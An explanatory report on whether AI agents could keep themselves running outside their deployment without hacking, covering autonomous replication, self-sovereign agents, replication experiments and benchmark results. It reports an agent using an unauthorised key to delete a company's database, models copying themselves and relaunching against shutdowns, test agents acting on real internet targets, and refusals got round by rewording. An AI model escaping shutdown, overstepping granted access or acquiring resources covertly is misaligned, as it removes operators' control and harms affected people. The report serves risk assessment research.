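# Whether an AI System Could Sustain Itself Outside Its Deployment Without Hacking

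## What would it mean for an AI system to sustain itself outside its deployment?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as browsing the web, running code or sending payments. People run agents for particular purposes, with particular permissions, on computers that somebody pays for. That setting is the agent's intended deployment, and the operator can normally stop the agent by closing the account or ending payment. An agent would sustain itself outside its deployment if it kept running on resources it had obtained for itself. Researchers usually discuss this possibility as a form of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent might get the resources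 it needs by breaking into computers, but it might also use access it already has, open accounts, earn money or find people willing to help.

An AI system could count as self-sustaining even if it depends on machines it did not make. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that no known organism is fully self-sufficient. Viruses depend entirely on their host's metabolism, and humans need amino acids from their food. By the same reasoning, an agent could rent its computers and still sustain itself, provided it could keep renting them after its operators stopped paying.

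### What such an agent would need

It would need five things: a model, compute, money, accounts and durability.

A trained model is, in practice, a file of numbers called weights, and whoever holds the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Many of the strongest models are hosted, so the weights stay on the provider's computers and customers send requests through an account. An agent built on a hosted model does not possess the model, and the provider can cut it off by closing the account. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file for anyone to download. Nobody can recall it afterwards, as Bengio and colleagues stress. Download sites can remove their copies, but copies stored elsewhere remain. An agent running on an open-weight model has no provider that could withdraw the model, but it still runs on a machine that someone owns.

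Compute is the processing power needed to run a model, whether owned or rented. Large models need a lot of it, so Hintze expects the covert spread of a current large model to be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Small models run on ordinary machines but can do less. An agent therefore needs more compute when its other tasks require a better model.

Rented compute costs money for as long as the agent runs. An agent is self-funding when it earns at least as much as it costs to run; until then, someone else covers the difference, knowingly or not. To spend or earn money, an agent usually needs accounts with hosts, payment firms or marketplaces. Many of these businesses run identity checks, meaning any steps that tie an account to a person or company, such as the "know your customer" checks of financial firms.

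Durability is the ability to keep running when something goes wrong. A host, provider or authority may shut down a running copy, which is called a takedown. An unpaid bill, a software update or an error that nobody is there to fix can also end it.

One of these resources can partly make up for the lack of another. A human supporter may provide both money and accounts, and an agent that still has working access to a company's servers doesn't have to pay for computing for a while. Evidence that agents fail at one task, such as opening accounts, therefore doesn't establish whether an agent that needs no new accounts could sustain itself.

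### Where hacking begins

Bengio and colleagues define hacking as using a weakness in a computer, network or program to get in without permission, to disrupt its work or to take information out. A non-hacking route is a way of getting resources without a break-in, though it may still be dishonest or illegal. An agent that poses as a human freelancer or gives a host a false name hasn't broken into anything, but it has deceived someone, and a person who did the same might be guilty of fraud. Phishing is a mixed case, because the message tricks a person into revealing a password, but logging in with that password is unauthorised access to a computer.

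It is harder to say whether using a password found by chance counts as hacking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent ran into a login problem, searched through unrelated files, found a powerful access key and used it to delete the company's production database and backups. A report in the AI Incident Database describes a 30-hour crisis for the firm and its customers. The agent did not have to break any access controls, because the key worked as designed. But nobody had given it that key for that job, and a carelessly stored key is arguably the kind of weakness that the definition of hacking covers.

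Under American law, whether access counts as hacking depends on permission. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In a 2016 case between Facebook and the company Power Ventures, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a platform could revoke a third party's access even where users had willingly shared their passwords. Power Ventures' continued access after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter was therefore unauthorised.

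In March 2026 a district court applied similar reasoning to an AI agent. Perplexity, an AI company, offered a browser assistant that shopped on Amazon for its users, and Amazon objected. According to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, the court distinguished the user's consent from the platform's and barred the assistant from the site. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit lifted that order in August in *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the appeals court held Amazon was unlikely to succeed because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

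The decision offers little guidance on self-sustaining agents. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Tool or Intruder* (2026) that Perplexity's assistant cannot operate without direction from the user and instructions from the company's servers. If nobody directs an agent, there is no user a court could attribute its access to.

It helps to sort the evidence by who gave the agent its access and what they believed at the time. Access that someone knowingly granted is the clearest non-hacking case. Access gained by lying to a person also involves no hacking, but it is dishonest. Credentials that the agent found are a separate category. The PocketOS deletion required no hacking skill, so it is poor evidence of that skill. It is also poor evidence that an agent could sustain itself on resources it was entitled to use.

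### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The wider idea got its usual name in 2023 from ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models and is now called METR. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, used "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, for a cluster of four abilities. An AI system has them to the extent that it can, on its own:

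- make money;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy has failed and adopt another.

Their examples of making money were freelance work and cybercrime, so the concept has covered both hacking and non-hacking routes from the beginning.

A system can count as capable of ARA without being able to steal its own weights or escape its developer. Kinniment and colleagues left this skill off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if the weights had already leaked or been stolen, in which case the agent would not need to escape. Their underlying concern was that evaluators could no longer put a firm limit on a system's risks once it could multiply outside human control, because they would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies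 might do with years of running time.

The same team built four agents from GPT-4 and an early Claude model and gave them twelve tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a targeted phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Those models are long out of date, but the concept is still in use, though its meaning has shifted somewhat. Bengio and colleagues list ARA among the capabilities relevant to loss of control, but they describe it only as a system's ability to create or maintain copies or variants of itself and don't mention earning money. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), lists "self-replication" among the possible sources of loss of control. A model that copies a file to another server may meet the narrower description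 without meeting most of the original one.

### The self-sovereign agent

A more recent definition, from computer scientists in Singapore and Berkeley, centres on money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses its title term for a persistent AI system that can keep itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without continued human participation. The paper lists four properties of such a system. Operational independence means it does its tasks without real-time human oversight. Resource autonomy means it obtains and spends enough resources to keep running without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can move, copy or restart itself across different computing infrastructure, so that no single party can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools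 as conditions change.

Such an agent need not have escaped from anyone. Qu and colleagues assume that it pursues a goal its developer set and does not change that goal; the developer may launch it and leave it running. In a rogue deployment, by contrast, an agent runs without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for it. The agent also need not hold any weights. It may pay for calls to someone else's model, which leaves it vulnerable to that model's provider, whereas ARA involves an agent installing its own model.

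The path to full self-sovereignty has four levels, and at each one people lose a way of stopping the agent. A level 1 agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, compute and means of payment. People can stop it by ending its process or revoking its credentials. A level 2 agent controls its own funds and expects to earn at least what it spends, so withdrawing the sponsor's money no longer stops it. It still depends on a particular host or on an account tied to an identity, and shutting down either can disable it.

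At level 3, the agent can start new copies of itself elsewhere and pass on its memory and other working state without human help. Shutting down one host then removes one copy, but the lineage persists. People can still end the lineage if they remove copies faster than new ones appear. A level 4 agent also revises its own strategies, tools and code in response to countermeasures, and no single company or authority controls it, though several acting together might. As Qu and colleagues define it, persistence only makes shutdown by any one actor difficult, and they suggest legal powers to freeze or seize an agent's funds.

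The levels are a useful scale, but real systems need not reach them in order. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a model, when it had the chance, copied code and weights that the researchers had presented as its own to new servers. The model did part of what level 3 involves without earning the income that level 2 involves.

Qu and colleagues call level 4, the self-sovereign agent, a near-term possibility, mainly because the component technologies already exist. But they concede that no fully self-sovereign agents existed when they wrote in April 2026, and that there was little evidence of agents supporting themselves economically for long in realistic conditions. Small errors build up over long tasks, and an agent that modifies itself can break what used to work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats tests of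 replication and resistance to shutdown as evidence about component capabilities, not as proof that current systems could cause full loss of control.

The dispute is about what happens when the parts have to work together. An agent that succeeds at each of twenty steps 95% of the time will complete all twenty only about 36% of the time, if failures are independent and it gets no second attempt. An agent that notices a failure and tries something else does much better, so the ability to recover may matter more than skill at any one step. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the necessary combination was beyond current systems. They also reported that the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so their judgement could soon be out of date.

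Some people expect cloud companies, platforms and governments to prevent such agents. Qu and colleagues respond that central control affects how common the agents are, not whether they can exist. That is probably right, but an agent can exist without sustaining itself. One that runs for a week before its host notices has hardly done so.

### Could it, would it, and would it last?

There are three separate questions: whether an AI system could sustain itself, whether it would try, and whether it would last. The first is about capability, or what the system can do when asked. The second is about propensity, or what it tends to do unasked. The third depends on both, and on how hosts, providers and authorities respond. People can easily mistake evidence on one question for evidence on another.

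The 2023 METR tests measured only capability. When a model refused a step, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a statement of willingness and let the model continue. This happened ten times in the phishing run, for about 6% of the agent's actions. The results therefore include steps the models would have declined to take on their own. The PocketOS case, by contrast, is evidence about propensity, because nobody asked the agent to look for a key. But the agent showed a propensity to finish an assigned job by unapproved means, and nothing in the accounts of the incident suggests that it was trying to keep itself running.

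Lasting is the hardest of the three to test, because a laboratory can supply a cooperative host and leave out everyone who would object. Bengio and colleagues come closest to addressing it. Besides capability and propensity, their conditions for loss of control include a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. That condition covers where an agent starts, but not how long it would survive once its host received a complaint or its payments failed.

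An agent may also try to keep itself running because someone told it to, which requires no inclination of its own beyond following instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that loss of control could follow from people deliberately releasing a highly agentic system, and Bengio and colleagues mention malice and a belief that AI should be under less human control as possible motives.

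## Why is breaking into computers not the only route?

People break into computers to get something stored on them or to use the machines themselves. Most of what an agent would need is also available without a break-in. Many trained models are free to download, and companies sell access to others. Hosting firms rent out compute by the hour. An agent could earn money, receive it as a gift or get it by fraud. Businesses routinely open accounts for new customers. Durability isn't sold as a product, but spare copies and a paid-up account provide some of it.

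This argument is only about whether hacking is necessary. If it is right, perfectly securing every computer would not by itself stop an agent from keeping itself running. The agent might still fail to meet all five needs at once, and it might find stealing easier than paying.

### Earlier statements of the argument

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) set out much of this before any AI agent could have acted on it. Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, supposed for the sake of argument that AI systems with roughly human skills were coordinating against humanity, and considered how they could stop people from switching them off. They might recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises, who would rent servers and acquire property. Because the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might find it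 very hard to detect the danger.

The allies were useful but not necessary. Karnofsky added in a footnote that AI systems could rent hardware themselves by impersonating a customer, since renting server time doesn't generally require anyone to show up in person. In another footnote, he wrote that they could sign agreements digitally and wire the money.

In Karnofsky's scenario for a world with only a few AI systems, however, one of them still had to start by hacking into enough servers to make some copies of itself. Allies, income and more servers came later. He concluded that the systems to worry about were those able to find enough security holes to get free. The break-in served to put a copy of the model beyond its owner's reach. When a developer publishes a model's weights, copies are beyond the developer's reach from the first download, so nobody needs to break in for that purpose.

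Later work distinguished acquiring resources from escaping. In 2024, METR described a "rogue replication" threat, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, scores the ability to obtain resources separately from the ability to take weights out of a developer's systems, according to the review of earlier research in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

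### A model to run

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. The developer of a closed model keeps them private, so an agent built on one would have to steal the weights to take the model with it. This is difficult, partly because the files are so large. In *Personality Self-Replicators*, eggsyntax (2026) estimates that a model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, and notes that some companies have introduced safeguards against the removal of their weights.

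But the agent may not need that particular model. It could pay for access to closed models, which include some of the best on the market, for as long as the provider tolerated the account. It could also download an open-weight model and find a machine to run it on, or pay a company to run one for it. With paid hosting, it would not need a suitable machine of its own, and no single company would control access to the model. Such hosting is already a large business. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one hosting firm, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day in August, twice the volume that OpenAI's developer service had handled in late March.

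How useful the second and third options are depends on how good open-weight models are. At the start of December 2026, the highest-scoring one was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in early November that Moonshot had made its flagship model available for independent deployment.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

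These lags grow by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Earlier flagship models were about two to six months behind at release, so the present gap is not unusual. The gap also compares only public models, and Raschka cautions that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

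How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones varies with the task. The lag is longer on cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. For an agent that has to manage its own affairs, the length of task it can handle probably matters more than its cybersecurity skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag on that measure at about 4.4 months. In its September comparison, closed models could do tasks of eight to twelve hours, but either kind of model would be adequate for tasks shorter than eight hours.

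Kimi's results are uneven too. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of command-line work, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It scored 31.5 on a test of rebuilding whole programs, where a commercial model scored 65.0. Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from the training data before the open release, and the model's score on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. This precaution against hacking has no equivalent for renting a server or paying a bill, because those are ordinary office skills that customers want a model to have.

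Downloadable models lag closed ones by a few months, which offers no lasting protection. If a closed model became able to manage its own upkeep, a downloadable model could probably do the same within a year, provided developers kept publishing at the current pace.

### What it takes to run one

The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is free to download, but few people own a machine that could run it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) puts the file at about 5.6 terabytes at full precision and 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, which is still far too much for a single machine with consumer graphics cards. Common data-centre processors have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so about eighteen would be needed just to hold the compressed file. Only about 104 billion parameters are active at each step, which reduces the amount of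 calculation, but the rest of the file still has to be available.

To use this model, an agent would therefore have to rent a substantial cluster or pay someone who already had one. According to the forum summary, Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for its hosted version, a third less than for the previous model. Paying by the token makes a very large model affordable for light use, but the agent then depends on a provider again.

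Mid-sized models need much less. Air and colleagues ran one with 122 billion parameters on two data-centre processors, at a rental cost of $5 to $8 an hour, and one with 27 billion on a single processor for $1 to $2 an hour. Running the smaller model continuously for 30 days would cost roughly $720 to $1,440. Air and colleagues also class that model as small enough to run on the best consumer hardware.

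Capability falls off quickly on the cheapest hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes an experiment for Anthropic that split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 17 minutes for a 400-token page. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a trial of a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer, with a list of three devices it was allowed to control. The model followed its rules for a while, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one informal trial, but it illustrates a trade-off: for now, the models that can run almost anywhere are the least able to sustain themselves.

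### When the memory persists and the model changes

An agent consists of a model, the software around it, instructions, and a memory of what it has done. The division between these parts is easy to see in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became very popular in early 2026. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. The rest of the software is public, and the agent can use any model it has access to.

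eggsyntax uses the term "personality self-replicator" for an agent that copies such files to another machine and starts a second agent from them. The harmless version is easy to imagine. A user tells her agent to set up a copy of itself on her own cloud account, and by morning there are two. The worrying version is one where nobody is in control of the copies, because the owner has lost interest or the agents are running somewhere the owner can't reach. No weights move in either case. Even with its history and to-do lists, such an agent takes up less than about a millionth of the space of a large weights file.

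Copies can also change. An agent that adds a line to its own instructions passes the line on to its copies, and the versions that are better at staying online will remain. eggsyntax sees a risk that agents could evolve this way without any of them intending it. eggsyntax compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, with scams, spam and wasted computing, and rates it well below the harm from models that copy their own weights. The concern is that copying text takes much less skill than copying weights, so the problem could arrive sooner. eggsyntax predicts this from how the software works, without a measured success rate.

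Such an agent is vulnerable because its host, model provider and payment firms can each cut it off. Defenders might also find a flaw in its software. When the post appeared in March 2026, only the most sophisticated models could support a long-running agent, and a few companies controlled them. That safeguard has since weakened. By Raschka's figures, no public closed model had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's present score before September, so the best downloadable model in December was stronger than anything on sale in March.

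If an agent loses access to one company's model and continues with another's, it may no longer be the same system. Its skills, its habits and the requests it refuses may change, because these come largely from the model's training. Notes that one model would follow as a plan might give another a reason to stop. If the agent had been running on Claude, for example, Claude would plainly not have survived the switch.

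But for somebody trying to end the activity, an agent that has changed models is in practice still the agent that its host received complaints about, just as a company that replaces all its staff still owes its debts. It has the same instructions, uses the same accounts and funds, and can pick up unfinished work from its notes. Qu and colleagues' definition of a self-sovereign agent fits this view, since it is about continued operation and doesn't require the agent to hold any weights. So it seems that an operation can sustain itself while its models change. If so, evidence about what one model tends to do unasked is little help in predicting how the operation will behave after a change of model.

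### Two studies of replication by hacking

The best-known recent experiments on self-copying did involve hacking. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research instructed agents to break into a prepared server and install a working model on it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the attempts it did not refuse, up from 6% for the version released nine months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B each succeeded in 33%. In a separate demonstration, the Qwen model copied itself from machine to machine across three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

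The test conditions favoured the agents. The researchers built each target with a single, simple weakness and no defences, told the agent where it was, and made sure the target had the processors to run the model. Few machines on the internet have such processors, and the researchers think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable. The agents also acted on instructions, so the results measure their capability rather than their propensity to do this unprompted.

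Claude and GPT could not copy themselves in the study because their weights stay with their developers, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model instead. The 81% is therefore the rate at which one model set up a different one. In some of the successful runs, the agent broke into a machine but got the weights without hacking. Instead of copying them from the first machine, it worked out, without being prompted, that the model was publicly available and downloaded it.

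In an October 2026 study, Zhou and Freeman tested whether AI models could spread across a simulated network of eight household devices instead of servers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but couldn't combine them. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and that copies would then spread slowly, doubling in number over days.

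Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that "the experiment was engineered to succeed", as Nolan reports. The researchers launched the programs with their own software and instructed them to spread, and the devices required no login. Kurtzer is right that the study did not show a small model replicating in realistic conditions. The model that ran on television boxes was also not the one that spread through the network. But the researchers had acknowledged much of this. Saxton quotes them as calling the results an upper bound and conceding, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." That small models could replicate in realistic conditions is still a forecast, based on their continuing to improve and on a test that left out one of the harder steps.

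Neither study settled whether an agent could find enough machines to break into, but a customer can rent machines instead. When the Palisade researchers wanted four suitable machines on three continents, they rented them from commercial providers.

### Objections to the argument

Renting a server creates an account, a payment history and usually a name attached to them, none of which an intruder would deliberately leave. How much of a disadvantage this is depends on whether anyone looks at the records. The victim of a break-in has a reason to investigate, but a host whose customer pays on time has much less. eggsyntax points out that an AI agent renting a server would look like any other web application that sends requests to a language model. Karnofsky made a similar point, that AI systems' activity might look like people renting servers for a trading business. Hacked machines can also be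 noticed, and Air and colleagues list large file transfers and unusual processor use among the signs that could reveal a copy.

Buying servers probably attracts less attention than hacking into them, but it is probably also easier to trace once someone investigates. An investigator can follow an invoice to an account, and from there to a means of payment and perhaps to other servers on the same account.

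Identity checks could stop an agent from becoming a customer. Whether they do depends on how strict they are and whether a person is willing to let the agent use their name, so answering this requires evidence about particular checks. An agent that already has a usable account does not face this obstacle.

A different objection is that any agent competent enough to rent servers, earn an income and keep its accounts in order for months could more easily hack. An agent that steals compute doesn't need money, which may be the hardest of the five requirements to meet. Air and colleagues' results give the objection some support, because success rates rose quickly between generations of the same model. If hacking is easier, the non-hacking route might be possible in principle but rarely used.

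Hacking may not always be easier, though. The 81% came from undefended targets, and the study didn't test whether a model could keep control of a hacked machine after its owner noticed. Models also refuse to hack more readily than they refuse to buy things. In the Palisade tests, the larger Qwen model refused 77 of 124 requests to attack the first target, often because it recognised unauthorised access. Rewording the request could get round such refusals, but a model would seldom refuse to rent a server in the first place. A model that is weak at hacking, or trained to avoid it, may still be good at routine tasks like this.

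The relative difficulty of hacking and buying can also change. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a growing effort to patch software across the internet after a series of critical flaws came to light in October. If that effort succeeds, hacking will become harder but buying will stay as easy, because patches don't stop a customer who has an account and pays the bill.

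The remedy Anthropic proposed after its study has the same limit. According to the Reuters report in KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, the company recommended strengthening systems to make it harder for AI agents to spread. That would help protect a neglected television box, but it wouldn't affect a server that its owner has chosen to rent out. Measures that would affect a purchase are up to the seller, so eggsyntax addresses most of the post's advice to hosts, model providers and financial firms. Governments could also restrict who may buy large amounts of compute, though people disagree about whether they should.

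Computer security still affects an agent that never hacks, because it determines which models the agent can run without a provider's consent. As long as developers prevent the theft of their closed weights, an agent running its own copy of a model has to use one that is some months behind the best.

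## What do controlled tests of the necessary skills show?

Releasing an AI agent would be the surest test of whether it could sustain itself, but doing so would be irresponsible. Evaluators instead supervise models and score them separately on tasks such an agent would have to manage, such as buying compute or restarting after a crash. Models have become much better at these tasks since 2023, but it is less clear whether any of them could complete the whole series in realistic conditions.

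### The first tests

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents on twelve tasks that they considered easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). An agent capable of ARA should therefore have passed most or all of them. Each agent tried every task once. Of the 48 runs, nine succeeded and three partly succeeded. Four of the nine successes were on the simplest task, finding a password in a file system.

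The agents failed at all the tasks closest to keeping themselves running. None got an open-weight model working on a rented server, though one got part of the way. None wrote a working script to restart its own software after a crash, and one agent's attempt would have shut that software down if it had been running on the machine. Another agent created a digital wallet but couldn't work out how to access the wallet's credentials.

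Most of the agents could propose a plausible plan and carry out many of its steps, but they couldn't recover when something went wrong. One agent got stuck in a loop on more than half of the tasks it didn't finish.

The researchers wanted the tasks to present different obstacles, so that scores wouldn't all jump at once when a single skill improved. For example, their agents often failed to open accounts with online services, so the researchers supplied the accounts for most tasks. The scores on those tasks measure what an agent could do with an account, but not whether it could get one.

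The researchers also warned against treating their results as an upper limit on the models' abilities. The release version of GPT-4 completed a few more of the tasks than a pre-release version, although OpenAI's extra training was meant to make it more helpful and less harmful, not better at replication. Such skills can apparently improve as a side effect of ordinary product development.

Google DeepMind published its own set of "self-proliferation" tasks in 2024. The most informative scores since then come from RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

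### The UK institute's scores

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. These cover obtaining weights, obtaining compute, copying a model onto that compute and staying there. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

That 60% is an average over tasks, each of which AISI ran ten times per model. A model could reach it by doing fairly well on every task, or by succeeding reliably at some and almost never at others. The breakdown by stage suggests that performance was uneven. The five top-scoring models did best at obtaining compute and money, and worst at copying themselves onto the compute and keeping their access to it.

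This result is mixed for the non-hacking route. Models were strongest at the steps that would replace a break-in, such as buying compute from a cloud provider, and weakest at durability, which an agent needs no matter how it gets its machines.

AISI lists passing "know your customer" identity checks among the skills that RepliBench tests, but it did not report a separate score for this skill in December 2025. A high average score for obtaining money could hide a low score on the one task that depends on proving who the customer is.

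AISI does not appear to have published newer replication scores by early December 2026, so the latest ones describe models that are well over a year old. Air and colleagues cite a METR estimate that the length of task agents can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months. If that pace held from August 2025 to December 2026, the tasks they could complete became about sixteen times longer. Completing longer tasks is not the same as replicating, but so large a gain would probably have removed at least some of the weaknesses seen in 2025.

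AI developers have also had reasons to measure these skills. Air and colleagues note that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability to track and one that would require safeguards.

### Staying online when copies disappear

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Shanghai AI Laboratory on the later stages, where AISI's models struggled. The researchers placed 21 model variants on a cluster, a group of machines that share work, and told each agent to keep its own service available to users. Meanwhile, an automated process kept shutting down running copies of the service, as a company might do to save resources.

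The researchers scored the agent on four stages: noticing that copies were disappearing, deciding to do something about it, launching at least one new copy, and moving the service somewhere the shutdowns would not affect it. The results below average the published scores over all 21 variants.

| Stage | Average success rate | Variants that always succeeded | Variants that never succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
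| Noticing the shutdowns | 90% | 18 | 1 |
| Deciding to act | 89% | 18 | 1 |
| Launching a new copy | 62% | 6 | 3 |
| Moving the service | 12% | 0 | 14 |

Launching a copy was a poor predictor of completing the move. Of the six variants that launched a copy in every run, three never completed the move, and the best completed it in 40% of runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest final score, 70%, with extended reasoning switched off, but scored 40% with it on.

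Many of the failures resemble those of the 2023 agents. Qwen 2.5 72B kept adding copies where the automated process was removing them. In one failed run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a stable copy, failed to identify the task as complete, and started creating more. Gemini 2.5 Flash launched too many copies in 80% of its runs and completed the move in only 20%. Outside a laboratory, surplus copies would cost money and might attract the host's attention, so creating them could shorten the time an agent keeps running.

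The experiment tests only one part of durability. Liu and colleagues gave the agents a cluster to run on and permission to start programs there, so no agent had to pay a bill or satisfy a hosting provider. None of the models was newer than May 2025, though the results appeared in February 2026 and the same researchers used later models, including GPT-5.2, in their experiments on other risks. The 12% average is therefore best read as describing early-2025 models, several of them small.

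*SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, rates models on replication and persistence separately. Its tests of open-weight and proprietary models also found "significant obstacles" to persistent replication. These included making decisions across several cooperating agents and retaining earlier information as a task goes on. An agent would need to retain such information to keep track of the servers it has rented and pay for them.

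### What a simulated service can show

Evaluators often simulate the outside world. In the 2023 phishing task, a researcher on the team intercepted the agent's emails and played the victim. AISI describes its replication tasks as simplified versions of the real actions and withholds the details of high-risk tests to prevent misuse.

A test with a simulated host or bank can show whether a model understands what the service requires, keeps accurate records and notices when a request has failed. A model that fails with a cooperative simulation will probably do no better with the real service. A pass is harder to interpret, because a simulated host may have no fraud department and is unlikely to review the account three weeks later or change its terms halfway through. AISI lists cost, delays and the difficulty of connecting different systems as further reasons why test results may not carry over.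 AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also says that even a perfect RepliBench score wouldn't necessarily mean a model could replicate itself, or would try to.

Tests can also make models look weaker than they are. AISI often cannot retrain the models it evaluates, and it doesn't always build custom software around them or give them as much computing power as they could use. In its cyber tests, two weeks of work on the software around one leading model raised its score by nearly ten percentage points. Someone determined to build a self-sustaining agent could spend much longer on such work.

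Testing agents on real services would remove some of these doubts, and trials in which agents run actual businesses already test earning money this way. But realistic tests can harm people outside the laboratory. On 28 July 2026, AISI detected unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. The evaluators had run one challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet.

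The evaluators gave the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then tightened internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered their design before resuming most of its testing around the start of October.

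That was a hacking test, but anyone testing replication on real services would face the same difficulty. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and found none whose results could be relied on to hold outside the test setting. It suggests that responsible researchers may never be able to produce such evidence for the most dangerous abilities. If this is right, realistic demonstrations are lacking partly because evaluators are cautious, so their absence is weaker evidence about what models can do.

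### From the parts to the whole

If an agent must complete four independent stages to sustain itself and succeeds at each one 60% of the time, its chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The chance is lower if the success rates vary but still average 60%. For example, rates of 90%, 80%, 50% and 20% give a chance of about 7%.

In practice, the stages are not independent. An agent that keeps careful track of its credentials in a run will do better at every stage of that run, so successes will tend to fall in the same runs. In the extreme case, where the same 60% of runs succeed at every stage, the chance of completing all four is 60%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed this pattern in the last two stages of the Shanghai experiment. Without extended reasoning, it launched a new copy in 70% of runs and completed the move in 70%, so every run that passed the third stage also passed the fourth.

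An agent can also succeed at one stage in a way that makes the next impossible, such as obtaining compute by renting a machine too small for its model.

Retries change the overall chance of success even more. If the agent gets two independent attempts at each stage, its chance of passing a given stage rises from 60% to 84%, and its chance of passing all four from 13% to about 50%. With three attempts per stage, the overall chance is about 77%. These figures are a best case, because a second attempt helps little if the agent repeats the same mistake. Outside a test, some failures also can't be retried. A host that has closed an account for suspected fraud is unlikely to accept the same customer again, and the agent can't recover the money it spent on a failed attempt.

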